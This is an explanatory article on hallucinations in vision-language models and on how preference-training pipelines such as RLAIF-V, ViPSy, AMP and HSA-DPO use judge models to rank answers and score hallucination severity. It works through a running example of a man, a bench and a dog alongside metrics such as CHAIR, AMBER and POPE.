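# Ranking the severity of hallucinations in a vision-language model's own answers with a stronger judge model

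## Hallucinations in image descriptions and training on ranked answers

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. It usually has three parts (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*). An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting module maps those vectors into the space where a language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Proposed uses include captioning photographs, reading medical scans and guiding people who cannot see well.

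Vision-language models give fluent answers that are often partly false. A model may describe a street correctly but add a bicycle that is not there. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the image does not support it. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human checkers found hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, then the most advanced model of its kind.

One remedy is to train the model on rankings of its own answers. The trained model (called the policy in papers) answers the same prompt about the same image several times. A second, usually stronger model, the judge (also called the labeler or annotator), decides which answers have worse hallucinations. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

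### Objects, attributes and relations

The first studies counted as hallucinations only objects that a caption named but the picture lacked. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), later work also counted wrong attributes, wrong relations between objects, or any inaccuracy.

Suppose a photo shows a man in a grey coat on a green bench, with a brown dog lying on the ground at his feet. "There is a child next to the bench" is an object hallucination, because there is no child in the photo. "The coat is blue" gets an attribute wrong. "The dog is lying on the bench" gets a relation wrong, since the dog and the bench are both there but the dog is on the ground.

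Definitions of these types vary between papers. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes a wrong position as an attribute error, along with wrong numbers and sizes, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, count only direct contact between two objects as a relation. Rates of "relation hallucinations" may therefore not be comparable across papers.

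Hallucinations most often involve objects. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked people to correct answers from Muffin, a 2023 vision-language model. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%. Models tend to invent plausible objects. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that roughly half of the objects that four models invented were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Much of the models' training text is based on this collection.

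Asked to describe the photo of the man and the dog, a model might give these four answers:

| Answer | Text | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | A man sits on a green bench. He wears a grey coat. A brown dog lies at his feet. A child stands next to the bench. A path runs behind them. A tall tree stands beside the path. | Invents a child |
| B | A man in a blue coat sits on a green bench. A black dog lies at his feet. There is a tree behind them. | Two wrong colours |
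| C | A man sits on a green bench. He wears a grey coat. A brown dog lies on the bench beside him. A path runs behind the bench. There is grass on both sides of the path. | Misplaces the dog |
| D | A man is sitting on a bench. A dog is with him. | None, but says little |

Deciding whether the one hallucinated child in answer A is worse than the two hallucinated colours in answer B means judging severity, which is separate from judging whether an answer contains a hallucination.

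### Sampling and preference pairs

A model can give four different answers to one prompt because each token is chosen at random. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. An early draw can change everything that follows. For example, once the answer contains the words "A child", the likely continuations are about where the child stands.

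Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, sample at temperature 1 when they train a model on its own answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, use the same image, prompt and settings for each answer and change only the random seed, the number that starts the series of draws. Answers produced this way are similar in style, so better and worse ones should differ mostly in what they say about the image.

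A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Four answers yield up to six pairs. Each pair records only the order of its two answers, so if the judge clearly prefers answer D to answer A but only narrowly prefers D to answer B, the data records both preferences the same way.

### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for text-only models. It replaced a longer procedure, in which one first trains a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. With the image added, the loss is

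$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, m)}\right)\right]$$

Here *m* is the image, *x* the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ(*y_w* | *x*, *m*) is the probability that the model being trained, with its current parameters θ, gives to the whole preferred answer, calculated as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. The logarithm of each fraction is therefore positive if training has made that answer more likely, negative if it has made it less likely, and 0 if the probability is unchanged.

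Inside the brackets, the change for the rejected answer is subtracted from the change for the preferred one, and the constant β scales the result. The logistic function σ converts this to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability, under the current model, that the preferred answer beats the rejected one. The negative logarithm is small when that number is near 1 and grows as the number approaches 0. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

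Before the first step both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. If training later raises the preferred answer's logarithm to +5 and lowers the rejected one's to −5, the gap is 10. RLAIF-V (Yu and colleagues) and *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) both use a β of 0.1. At that value the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31, and widening the gap would still reduce it considerably. With β at 0.5 the same gap gives a loss below 0.01, and training on that pair has nearly stopped. A larger β thus keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

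β has that role because the formula comes from maximizing the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues showed that at the optimum, the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of a fraction, the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, and DPO doesn't need a reward model.

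Each training step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The push is stronger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate. The weight depends on the model's probabilities and not on how bad the rejected answer is, so a pair whose rejected answer invents a child starts with the same weight as one whose rejected answer gets a colour slightly wrong. The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more.

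### Where the pairs come from

The formula works for any two answers, whoever wrote them, and researchers have obtained pairs in four ways.

In RLAIF-V, the model being trained writes all the answers and a judge ranks them, as it might rank A to D. The focus here is training on pairs from such rankings, with other sources of pairs as comparisons.

A judge can also rank answers that other models wrote. In VLFeedback, a public dataset that Liang and colleagues use, GPT-4V rated answers from a pool of 12 vision-language models.

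Alternatively, a human or machine editor can correct the trained model's answer. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. Answer A would then be paired with a copy that omits the sentence about the child.

The last method works in reverse, starting with a correct description, inserting errors into a copy, and marking the copy as rejected. The pair looks much like the edited one, but the trained model may never make the inserted errors itself.

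On-policy answers are ones that the trained model would itself be likely to give, and off-policy answers come from elsewhere, such as another model or an editor. Reinforcement learning uses "on-policy" more strictly, only for data sampled from the current version of the model, which become off-policy with the next update. For DPO, Yang and colleagues use a looser definition and call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. The threshold has to be very small because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is about two in ten billion.

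By that standard, a model's own samples are on-policy. A corrected rewrite keeps most of the model's wording, but a few substituted words can make the model very unlikely to produce the whole answer. A human-written description may even count as on-policy if the model saw it in earlier training. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) similarly distinguishes methods that alter answers from methods that sample them. Its own method doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the trained model writes every answer but with a judge's notes on the image's contents added to the prompt.

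The approach grew out of human feedback. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers pick the less hallucinated of two sampled answers, and gathered 10,000 such choices for $3,000. RLHF-V (December 2023) had people correct faulty passages instead of ranking answers, for some 1,400 prompts. It argued that annotators often cannot agree on an order because long answers each have merits and flaws. Silkie, from the same month, replaced the human annotators with GPT-4V and trained on its ratings in the VLFeedback dataset. RLAIF-V (2024) used open-weight judges and answers sampled from the model being trained.

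### How researchers count hallucinations

Most papers count objects, because a program can do it. The standard measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{answers with an invented object}}{\text{all answers}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

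The first form originally counted single-sentence captions. For today's longer descriptions, it gives the hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. The other form gives the rate per mention, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. For example, one caption describes a woman with a phone on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects is invented, so the rate per mention is 0.33, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. To find the objects, the program looks up each word in a list of synonyms for 80 MSCOCO object types and compares the result with the image's labels and human-written captions. Object HalBench applies both forms to detailed descriptions of MSCOCO images, and some papers report the same two rates on a separate MSCOCO sample.

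In the example of the man and his dog, this measure would not count B's colours or C's misplaced dog, because neither answer invents an object. A may also pass. The synonym list maps "player" to "person", and if it does the same for "child", the program will find a person in both the answer and the picture. The hallucination rate could then be zero, even though three of the four answers contain a hallucination.

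CHAIR scores also vary with answer length. Li and colleagues gave mPLUG-Owl, an early vision-language model, two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for a short caption and the other for a brief description. Answers averaged 36 words with the first prompt and 99 with the second, and the share containing an invented object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%.

Scores also don't carry over well between papers, so they are safe to compare only within one. Many of these studies train LLaVA-1.5-7B, and four of them report a rate per answer of 51% to 55% on Object HalBench before training. But its rate per mention before training is 13.9% in Liang and colleagues' paper and 15.7% in *Beyond Seeing*, compared with 25.9% in Nam and Jeong's and 27.8% in RLAIF-V. Since the model is the same, the prompts or the counting must differ.

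AMBER, the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, has 1,004 images and a richer set of labels. For free descriptions it gives four numbers, each an average over all images:

- CHAIR here is the share of the objects in an answer that are not in the image.
- Cover, a measure of coverage, is the share of the image's labelled objects that the answer mentions.
- Hal is the share of answers with at least one invented object.
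- Cog is the share of an answer's objects that stand on a list of absent things which annotators thought a model likely to imagine in that image.

Suppose the labels for the photo are man, coat, bench, dog, path, tree, grass and lamp post. Answer A names six of these and the child, so its CHAIR is 1/7, or 14%, and its Cover is 75%. D has a perfect CHAIR of 0% but a Cover of only 38%. A model that learned to answer like D would appear free of hallucinations on three of the four metrics.

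Hal has the opposite bias, against models that mention more objects, because each extra mention is another chance to make a mistake. In Liang and colleagues' tests, InternVL3-8B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B had almost the same CHAIR before any preference training (7.5% and 7.7%). But InternVL3 covered 71% of the labelled objects and had a Hal of 62%, while LLaVA covered 52% and had a Hal of 36%.

AMBER does test attributes and relations, but only through yes-or-no questions. POPE tests objects the same way, with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?". Li and colleagues designed it so that half the correct answers are yes and half are no. They pick the absent objects in one of three ways, either at random, from the most frequent objects, or, in the adversarial version, from the objects that most often occur with those in the image. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic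 Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the usual edition as having six questions for each of 500 images from each of three datasets, or 27,000 questions across the three ways of picking. Papers often report F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's yes answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects it confirms). A model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7%, so a score in the high sixties does not show that a model can tell present objects from absent ones. POPE also cannot show what a model would mention in a description of its own.

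MMHal-Bench is closer to ordinary use. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 open-ended questions about images, of eight types, and had GPT-4 score the answers. In the original version, GPT-4 is not given the image. It compares the answer with a human reference and a list of object labels, so it can miss an error or mark a true statement as false when that text doesn't contain enough information. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with about 20% of the scores checked by hand, and instead uses a judge that is given the image. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4's scores only for informativeness and had people decide which answers contained hallucinations.

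The same team built MHumanEval, in which people mark every hallucinated passage in answers to 146 prompts drawn from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. It is small and costly to repeat for each new model, but it covers every type of error. GPT-4V's rate of 45.9% comes from this test, and only 22.6% of its answers contained an invented or mistaken object. About half of the answers that people found faulty therefore had only other kinds of error, which object counts miss.

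## How the pipelines score and order several answers

A pipeline has to order several sampled answers before it can turn them into a preference pair. A judge may rate each answer as a whole, pick the best and worst of a set, or check an answer one claim (a single checkable statement) at a time. Some methods need no judge because they deliberately produce answers of unequal quality. Almost every method puts the four answers about the man and his dog in a different order.

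### Rating whole answers

For the VLFeedback dataset, on which Silkie was trained, GPT-4V rated each answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (how well the answer matches the image) and ethics. Only the visual faithfulness rating concerns hallucination. If a ranking combines all three ratings, a detailed and useful answer with an invented object can rank above a plain, accurate one. The answers also came from 12 models, so those in a pair can differ in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in accuracy. The trained model may learn any of these differences.

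As a comparison for RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues tried a whole-answer prompt that scores hallucination separately. The judge starts from 0 and adds up to three points:

- one point if the answer names no object that is missing from the image
- one point if the attributes and position of every object in the answer match the image
- one point if the relations between those objects match the image

The judge writes a short justification and then the total. A second prompt scores helpfulness, also out of three.

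Under these rules D gets 3. B gets 2, since only its colours are wrong. C gets 1, because a dog on the bench has both the wrong position and the wrong relation to the bench. A loses the point for objects, and a strict judge would also withhold the other two, because a child who isn't there has no correct position. B, with two errors, ranks above C, with one, because the scale counts the kinds of error in an answer. Ten wrong colours therefore lower the score by the same amount as one.

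The open-weight judge was also bad at this task, and people disagreed with far more of the resulting pairs than with pairs from RLAIF-V's own procedure.

### Picking the best and the worst

In ViPSy, the method of Nam and Jeong, the judge receives the image and eight answers in a single call and picks the best and the worst without scoring any of them. Those two become the preferred and the rejected answer, and the other six go unused. The default judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model about ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model that Nam and Jeong train.

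The prompt defines the best answer as the one that the image supports most fully, without unsupported details, and the worst as the one that adds unsupported objects, people, actions, attributes or scene details. It also instructs the judge to prefer a worst answer that is "plausible but likely unsupported" to one that is only short or generic. Without that instruction, the judge might choose an answer like D as the worst because it gives too little detail, and the pair would then teach the model to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

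Under this prompt, the judge can still choose a short answer as the best, and D would probably win here. To choose the worst, the judge would have to weigh the errors in A (the child), B (the two colours) and C (the dog) without instructions on which kind of error is worse. The judge therefore assesses severity, but the training data records only the outcome.

The prompt has no option for a tie either. If all eight answers are equally accurate, the judge still has to name a best and a worst, and the resulting pair provides no information about hallucination.

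The judge also prepares the notes that the trained model receives before it writes the eight answers. The trained model first describes the image eight times, and a text-to-image model draws a new picture from each description. The judge compares each new picture with the original, lists what the two have in common, and merges the eight lists into one, which Nam and Jeong call a visual cue. If a description invents a child, the child might appear in the new picture but would not be in the original, so it should stay off the list.

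The answers still vary in accuracy. For one photo with a single bicycle on the left, the preferred answer places it correctly, while the rejected answer puts it on the right and adds a second bicycle. The DPO prompts leave out the cue, so the model has to learn to give the better answer from the image alone.

Choosing only the two extremes takes less work than comparing eight answers in pairs, which would require 28 comparisons and might not even produce an order. In *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected such comparisons from people and from GPT-4V for sets of three answers. About 14% of the human cases and 11% of GPT-4V's were circular, with the first answer beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. No ranking can fit circular preferences, although they occurred less often than the 25% expected from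 coin flips.

### Counting rejected claims

Circles cannot arise if every answer gets its own score. RLAIF-V computes such a score from many small judgements:

1. The trained model writes several answers that differ only in their random seeds.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims. Its prompt asks for self-contained factual sentences and tells it to leave out opinions.
3. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
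4. The judge receives the image and one question at a time. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
5. The score of an answer is minus the number of its rejected claims, so 0 is the best possible score.
6. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, with the higher-scoring answer preferred. Yu and colleagues keep at most two such pairs per prompt, chosen at random.
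7. They then drop pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until the preferred and rejected answers differ in average length by less than one word.
8. After DPO training on these pairs, the updated model answers a new set of prompts and the procedure starts again. Yu and colleagues run four rounds with 4,000 prompts each.

Splitting the answers is meant to make the judge's task easier. A model that grades whole paragraphs badly may still correctly judge whether a clock reads 11:20. LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger open-weight model, judged the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In another experiment, OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, judged its own answers.

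For the splitting and rewriting, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples from Llama 3 70B. The procedure is still slow. Collecting the data for LLaVA-1.5-7B took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the training took six hours.

Step 4 only checks which of the judge's probabilities is larger, so a claim the judge rejects by a narrow margin counts as much as one it rejects by a wide margin. Keeping the probabilities would still not measure severity. The judge can give a very high probability that a coat isn't blue and a near-even probability that a child is standing behind a bench, although an invented child would be the worse mistake.

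Here is one reasonable way to split the four answers, with the claims that an accurate judge would reject:

| Answer | Claims | Rejected | Score | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 (the child) | −1 | 11% |
| B | 6 | 2 (blue coat, black dog) | −2 | 33% |
| C | 7 | 1 (dog on the bench) | −1 | 14% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Five of the six possible pairs are usable. D ranks above each of the others, and A and C both rank above B. A and C tie, so they don't form a usable pair. The invented child counts the same as the misplaced dog, and the two wrong colours together count as twice as bad as either. Someone who can't see the photo and relies on the description would probably consider the invented child the worst error.

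The count also depends on how the language model splits the text. "A child stands next to the bench" could become two claims, that there is a child and that the child stands next to the bench. The judge would reject both, and A would tie with B. An answer that invents a child with a red hat and a balloon might lose three or four points. The count therefore penalizes elaborate inventions more than brief ones, but only because they take more claims to describe.

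D wins every pair it is in, although it is the shortest answer, with 12 words compared with 38 for A, 36 for C and 24 for B. If two of the five usable pairs are kept at random, there is a 90% chance that D is the preferred answer in at least one of them. The length filter in step 7 is meant to limit this effect, and it is likely to remove pairs in which D is preferred. But the filter works on the average across the whole dataset, so such a pair can survive if the preferred answers in other pairs are longer than the rejected ones.

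The filter also counts words rather than information. Remarks about the mood of a scene make an answer longer but cannot lower its score, because the splitting step leaves out opinions.

The judge's mistakes also favour short answers. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a flawless answer would lose one point on average if it made 20 claims, but only 0.1 points if it made two.

Dividing the number of rejected claims by the total would correct for this. In the example, it would also break the tie between A and C in favour of A, which makes more true statements. But when Yu and colleagues tried it, the trained model invented objects in 27.1% of its answers on Object HalBench, compared with 13.3% with the plain count. One likely reason is that adding safe statements to an answer lowers its share of rejected claims without removing any inventions.

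### Ranking whole lists

Training can also use a whole ranked list at once. Zhang and colleagues do this in AMP, short for Automated Multi-level Preference, by adding up the DPO loss over every pair in a list of *K* answers. For one prompt, the sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=0}^{K-2}\;\sum_{j=i+1}^{K-1} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_i - h_j)\big), \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, m)}$$

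The answers are ordered from *y*₀ (best) to *y*ₖ₋₁ (worst), and *h* is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. Four answers give six terms, one for each pair, and five give ten. In a list of four, the worst answer is rejected in three pairs, while the second-best is rejected in one and preferred in two. With a list, unlike a single pair, an answer's rank therefore affects how strongly training pushes it down.

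The model trained with this loss sometimes began to repeat words and phrases, even though the loss was falling normally. Better and worse answers were both becoming less likely, which the DPO loss allows. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the best answer in each list.

AMP uses answers from several models, not just the one being trained. In the main version, LLaVA models of four sizes, from 2 to 34 billion parameters, each answer the prompt, and a reference answer from an existing dataset is ranked first. Zhang and colleagues assume that larger models give better answers, and they use a single model family to keep the style similar. Another version uses copies of one model trained on different amounts of data.

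A program then checks the assumed order against the reference answer. It extracts noun phrases from each answer and the reference and compares them using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors. A phrase in the reference counts as matched if its similarity to some phrase in the answer is above 0.85. The program does the same with whole sentences and averages the two results. The answer that matches the largest share of the reference ranks highest, and similarity scores break ties.

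This check looks for each phrase of the reference in the answer. It doesn't check whether the answer's phrases appear in the reference, so it rewards coverage but wouldn't lower A's score for adding the child. If the reference mentioned all eight labelled things in the photo, D could match at most three and would probably come last, whereas RLAIF-V's count puts it first.

AMP nevertheless lowered hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate was 61% before this training. Afterwards it was 47% with two answers per list, 42% with three, 35% with four and 41% with five. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the five-answer lists contain more ranking errors. When GPT-4V ranked the answers instead of the matching program, the rate was 44%.

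Some of the finer comparisons are less convincing. With four answers per list, training on all six pairs gave a rate of 35%, compared with 40% for only the three pairs of neighbouring answers. With three answers, the extra pair made no real difference (44% and 43%). MMHal-Bench is so small that each percentage point is about one question, so a five-point gap could easily be chance.

The same caution applies to a piece of possible evidence against ViPSy's choice of extremes. Pairing the worst answer with the one just above it gave a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 57% when the worst answer was paired with a better one. But when the reference was the preferred answer, it made little difference whether the rejected answer was the next best or the one after that.

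Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RRHF-V*, damage a good description in stages to avoid the problem of ranking. They start with a reference description and have a language model split it into *N* statements and list the objects, attributes and relations in each. They then introduce errors by swapping two objects, swapping two attributes, or replacing an object with another that often appears in similar scenes. Each version's score is *N*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of damaged statements, so the score equals the number of statements still intact. A description with four statements gives five versions, with scores from 4 down to 0.

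The number of inserted errors sets the order of the answers, so no judge is needed. But a model is unlikely to write some of these errors itself, such as "a colorful swimsuit is wearing the man". Swapping the subject and object can also leave a statement true, because if a man is beside a dog, the dog is also beside the man.

The training formula has three parts. One trains the model to imitate the undamaged description. Another, the rank loss, compares every two versions in the list:

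$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{S_i < S_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

*S* is a version's score, and *p* is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns it. Averaging stops length alone from lowering *p*. If a worse version has a *p* of −0.8 and a better one has −0.9, the pair adds 0.1 to the loss. Once the better version has the higher *p*, the pair adds nothing, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap.

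The last part, the margin loss, sets the target gap between the best version and each of the others. This gap grows by a constant amount with each step down the list, so a description with three damaged statements should end up further below the best one than a description with only one. Every damaged statement counts the same, however serious the error. None of the three parts needs a reference model.

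On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an F1 of 74.7 before this training. Imitation alone raised it to 79.1, adding the rank loss brought it to 81.6, and all three parts together reached 84.6. So a little under half of the gain came from imitating good descriptions, which involves no ranking. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of damaged versions. The F1 was 73.2 with one, 84.6 with five, and only 60.3 with ten, which is well below the original model. Ordinary DPO scored only 64.1 in their tests. Because DPO made the model so much worse, beating it is weak evidence that lists are better than pairs.

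### Ranking without a stronger judge

A model sometimes contradicts its own descriptions. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, described a room with a television mounted on the wall, but answered "no" when asked whether the television was mounted there. Han, Hao and colleagues use such contradictions to rank answers in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025). They expect the short answers to be more reliable, because a long description leaves more room for guesses based on what usually appears in such scenes.

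The trained model writes three descriptions of an image. A program lists the objects in each and asks the same model a question about each object, such as "Is there a knife in the image?". Of two descriptions, the one with fewer "no" answers is preferred, and descriptions with equal counts are not paired. This resembles RLAIF-V's count, except that the model checks its own descriptions and checks only whether the objects exist.

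Answers to questions about an image are often too short to check in this way. In these cases, the model first writes a description related to the question and then answers the question. GPT-4 extracts claims about attributes and relations from both texts and turns them into yes-or-no questions, but the trained model again does the judging.

Han and colleagues checked 100 of the short questions by hand for each of two models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's negative answers were correct 94% of the time when the question was whether an object was present, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations.

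That may explain why counting attributes and relations in the descriptions did not help. After training, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 12.5% when only objects were counted and 15.2% when attributes and relations were counted too. This rate only covers object errors, so it favours a ranking that concentrates on objects. But F1 on AMBER's broader yes-or-no questions did not improve either; it was 83.3 with objects alone and 83.2 with the other claims included.

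This method would find one error in A and none in the other three answers, since it doesn't check B's colours or C's misplaced dog. B, C and D would tie, leaving three pairs, each with A as the rejected answer. D would no longer beat B and C, so the ranking would favour short answers a little less than RLAIF-V's count does, but only because the method misses the errors in B and C.

Han and colleagues also compared the plain count with the share of objects denied. Like Yu and colleagues, they got better results with the count, which gave a hallucination rate of 12.5%, compared with 14.6% for the share.

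They then tested directly what it costs to protect informative answers. In this version, the preferred answer had to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Trained, plain count | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| Trained, preferred answer has at least as many claims | 57.8% | 25.9% |

With the extra rule, the model mentioned more of what was in the images and hallucinated less than before training, but most of the reduction in hallucinations seen without the rule was gone. The rule removed 53% of the pairs, so part of the difference may come from having less training data. In the example, it would remove all three pairs. A mentions seven objects, including the child, which is more than any other answer mentions.

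### Judge calls, ties and severity

The methods differ greatly in how much they ask of a judge:

| Method | Judge calls per answer | Ties | Closest thing to a severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, three-point rating | 2 (hallucination and helpfulness) | Not paired | Number of error types |
| Nam and Jeong, ViPSy | 10 for every 8 answers (9 for the cue, 1 for the choice) | Not allowed | The judge's choice of the worst answer |
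| Yu and colleagues, RLAIF-V | 1 per claim | Not paired | Number of rejected claims |
| Zhang and colleagues, AMP | None | Broken by text similarity | Place in the list |
| Chen and colleagues, RRHF-V | None | Do not arise | Number of damaged statements |
| Han and colleagues, self-consistency | 1 per object, answered by the trained model | Not paired | Number of objects denied |

The number of calls only roughly indicates how much computation a pipeline needs. RLAIF-V would need 24 calls for the four example answers, but each call is a short question with a one-word answer. ViPSy makes its choice in one call, but the judge has to process eight long descriptions and compare them all with the image.

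None of these methods scores the severity of an individual hallucination. Most count errors, and converting the ranking into separate pairs for DPO discards even the counts. Dropping ties loses more information. For example, A and C have one error each, so choosing between them requires deciding whether an invented child is worse than a misplaced dog, but RLAIF-V never pairs them.

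## Severity scales and what they add to training

A few methods score how bad each hallucination is and use the score in training. The papers that introduced them report slightly lower hallucination rates than with plain DPO, but another team tested one of these methods and found no gain.

All of these methods train on rewrites, in which another model corrects a single answer from the trained model. RLAIF-V and ViPSy instead have a judge rank several of the trained model's samples. Results from the rewriting methods show whether severity scores help DPO on rewritten pairs, but the effect on ranked samples could differ.

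### Four meanings of severity

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, define severity as damage to the viewer's understanding of the scene. Their method is HSA-DPO, short for hallucination severity-aware DPO. It scores each sentence:

- 0 if it contains no hallucination
- 1 (minor) if it gets a small detail wrong and the overall picture survives
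- 2 (moderate) if the error is noticeable but the scene is still understandable
- 3 (major) if a serious error or an invented element fundamentally changes how the viewer understands the scene

In the example of the man and his dog, B's two wrong colours would get 1 each, C's misplaced dog 2, and A's invented child 3. A more lenient judge might give the child a 2, because the scene is still a man on a bench with his dog.

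GPT-4 and GPT-4V produced the first scores. For descriptions, GPT-4 received a list of the objects in the image and their positions instead of the image. For answers to questions, GPT-4V received the image. Both named the type of each hallucination, scored its severity and gave reasons. Xiao and colleagues then trained an open-weight model to do the same. This detector checks new answers from the model being trained, and LLaVA rewrites them to remove the errors. Collecting 16,000 pairs this way cost $600, compared with $1,600 for GPT-4V and $4,800 for human annotators.

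HD-DPO, or hallucination-differentiated DPO, scores something closer to stubbornness. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, first have GPT-4V find, explain and correct the errors in an answer. They then test whether the trained model can recognize its own faulty sentences:

1. The model receives the image and one faulty sentence, and has to say whether the sentence contains a hallucination. If it says yes, the sentence gets a self-check score of 0.5.
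2. If it says no, it gets the same question again, this time with GPT-4V's explanation of the error. A yes now gives a score of 1, and another no gives 1.5.
3. The self-check score is multiplied by a score for the types of error in the sentence. One type counts as 1, and each further type adds 0.5. If one of the types is an invented or mistaken object, the type score also goes up by a factor of 1.2.

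Xu and colleagues count error types rather than individual errors because several errors about one object are hard to separate. A sentence with a wrong coat colour and a wrong bench colour therefore scores no higher than a sentence with only one of them. Since 6.1% of faulty sentences contain more than one type of error, the self-check usually determines the score.

Under this definition, the invented child could score 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8, depending on when the model retracts it. If the model retracts the child immediately but keeps repeating the claim about the blue coat, the coat scores 1.5 and the child 0.6. This scoring makes sense if training should concentrate on errors the model can't detect by itself, but it is a weak guide to which error would mislead a reader more. The factor of 1.2 doesn't measure harm either, because Xu and colleagues chose it by comparing how often object errors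 and other errors occur.

The self-check can also give some of the largest weights to GPT-4V's mistakes. If GPT-4V marks a true sentence as false and the trained model correctly defends it twice, the sentence gets the maximum self-check score. Such cases should be uncommon, since Xu and colleagues found GPT-4V's detections and corrections 93.5% accurate in a manual check.

For their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), Yang and colleagues have GPT-4V rate the accuracy of each sentence from 1 to 4. A 4 means the sentence is accurate and relevant. A 3 means it needs a small correction, such as a different number or size, and a 2 means it has a substantial error, such as a wrong object or relation. A 1 means the sentence is completely wrong or irrelevant.

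This scale also penalizes missing details. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the trained model correctly mentions a vase in the background. GPT-4V gives the sentence a 3 and labels it an image recognition error because it omits the flowers in the vase.

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score how confident and specific a hallucination is, but they use the score only to evaluate models, not to train them. Each of their 600 synthetic images lacks the detail that the prompt asks about, such as the hands on a clock or a legible name on a badge. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer a score of 1 for a refusal, 2 for a description that avoids the missing detail, 3 for a vague or hedged guess, 4 for a confident, specific answer, and 5 for an elaborate invention. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and a note that the information is missing, but not the image.

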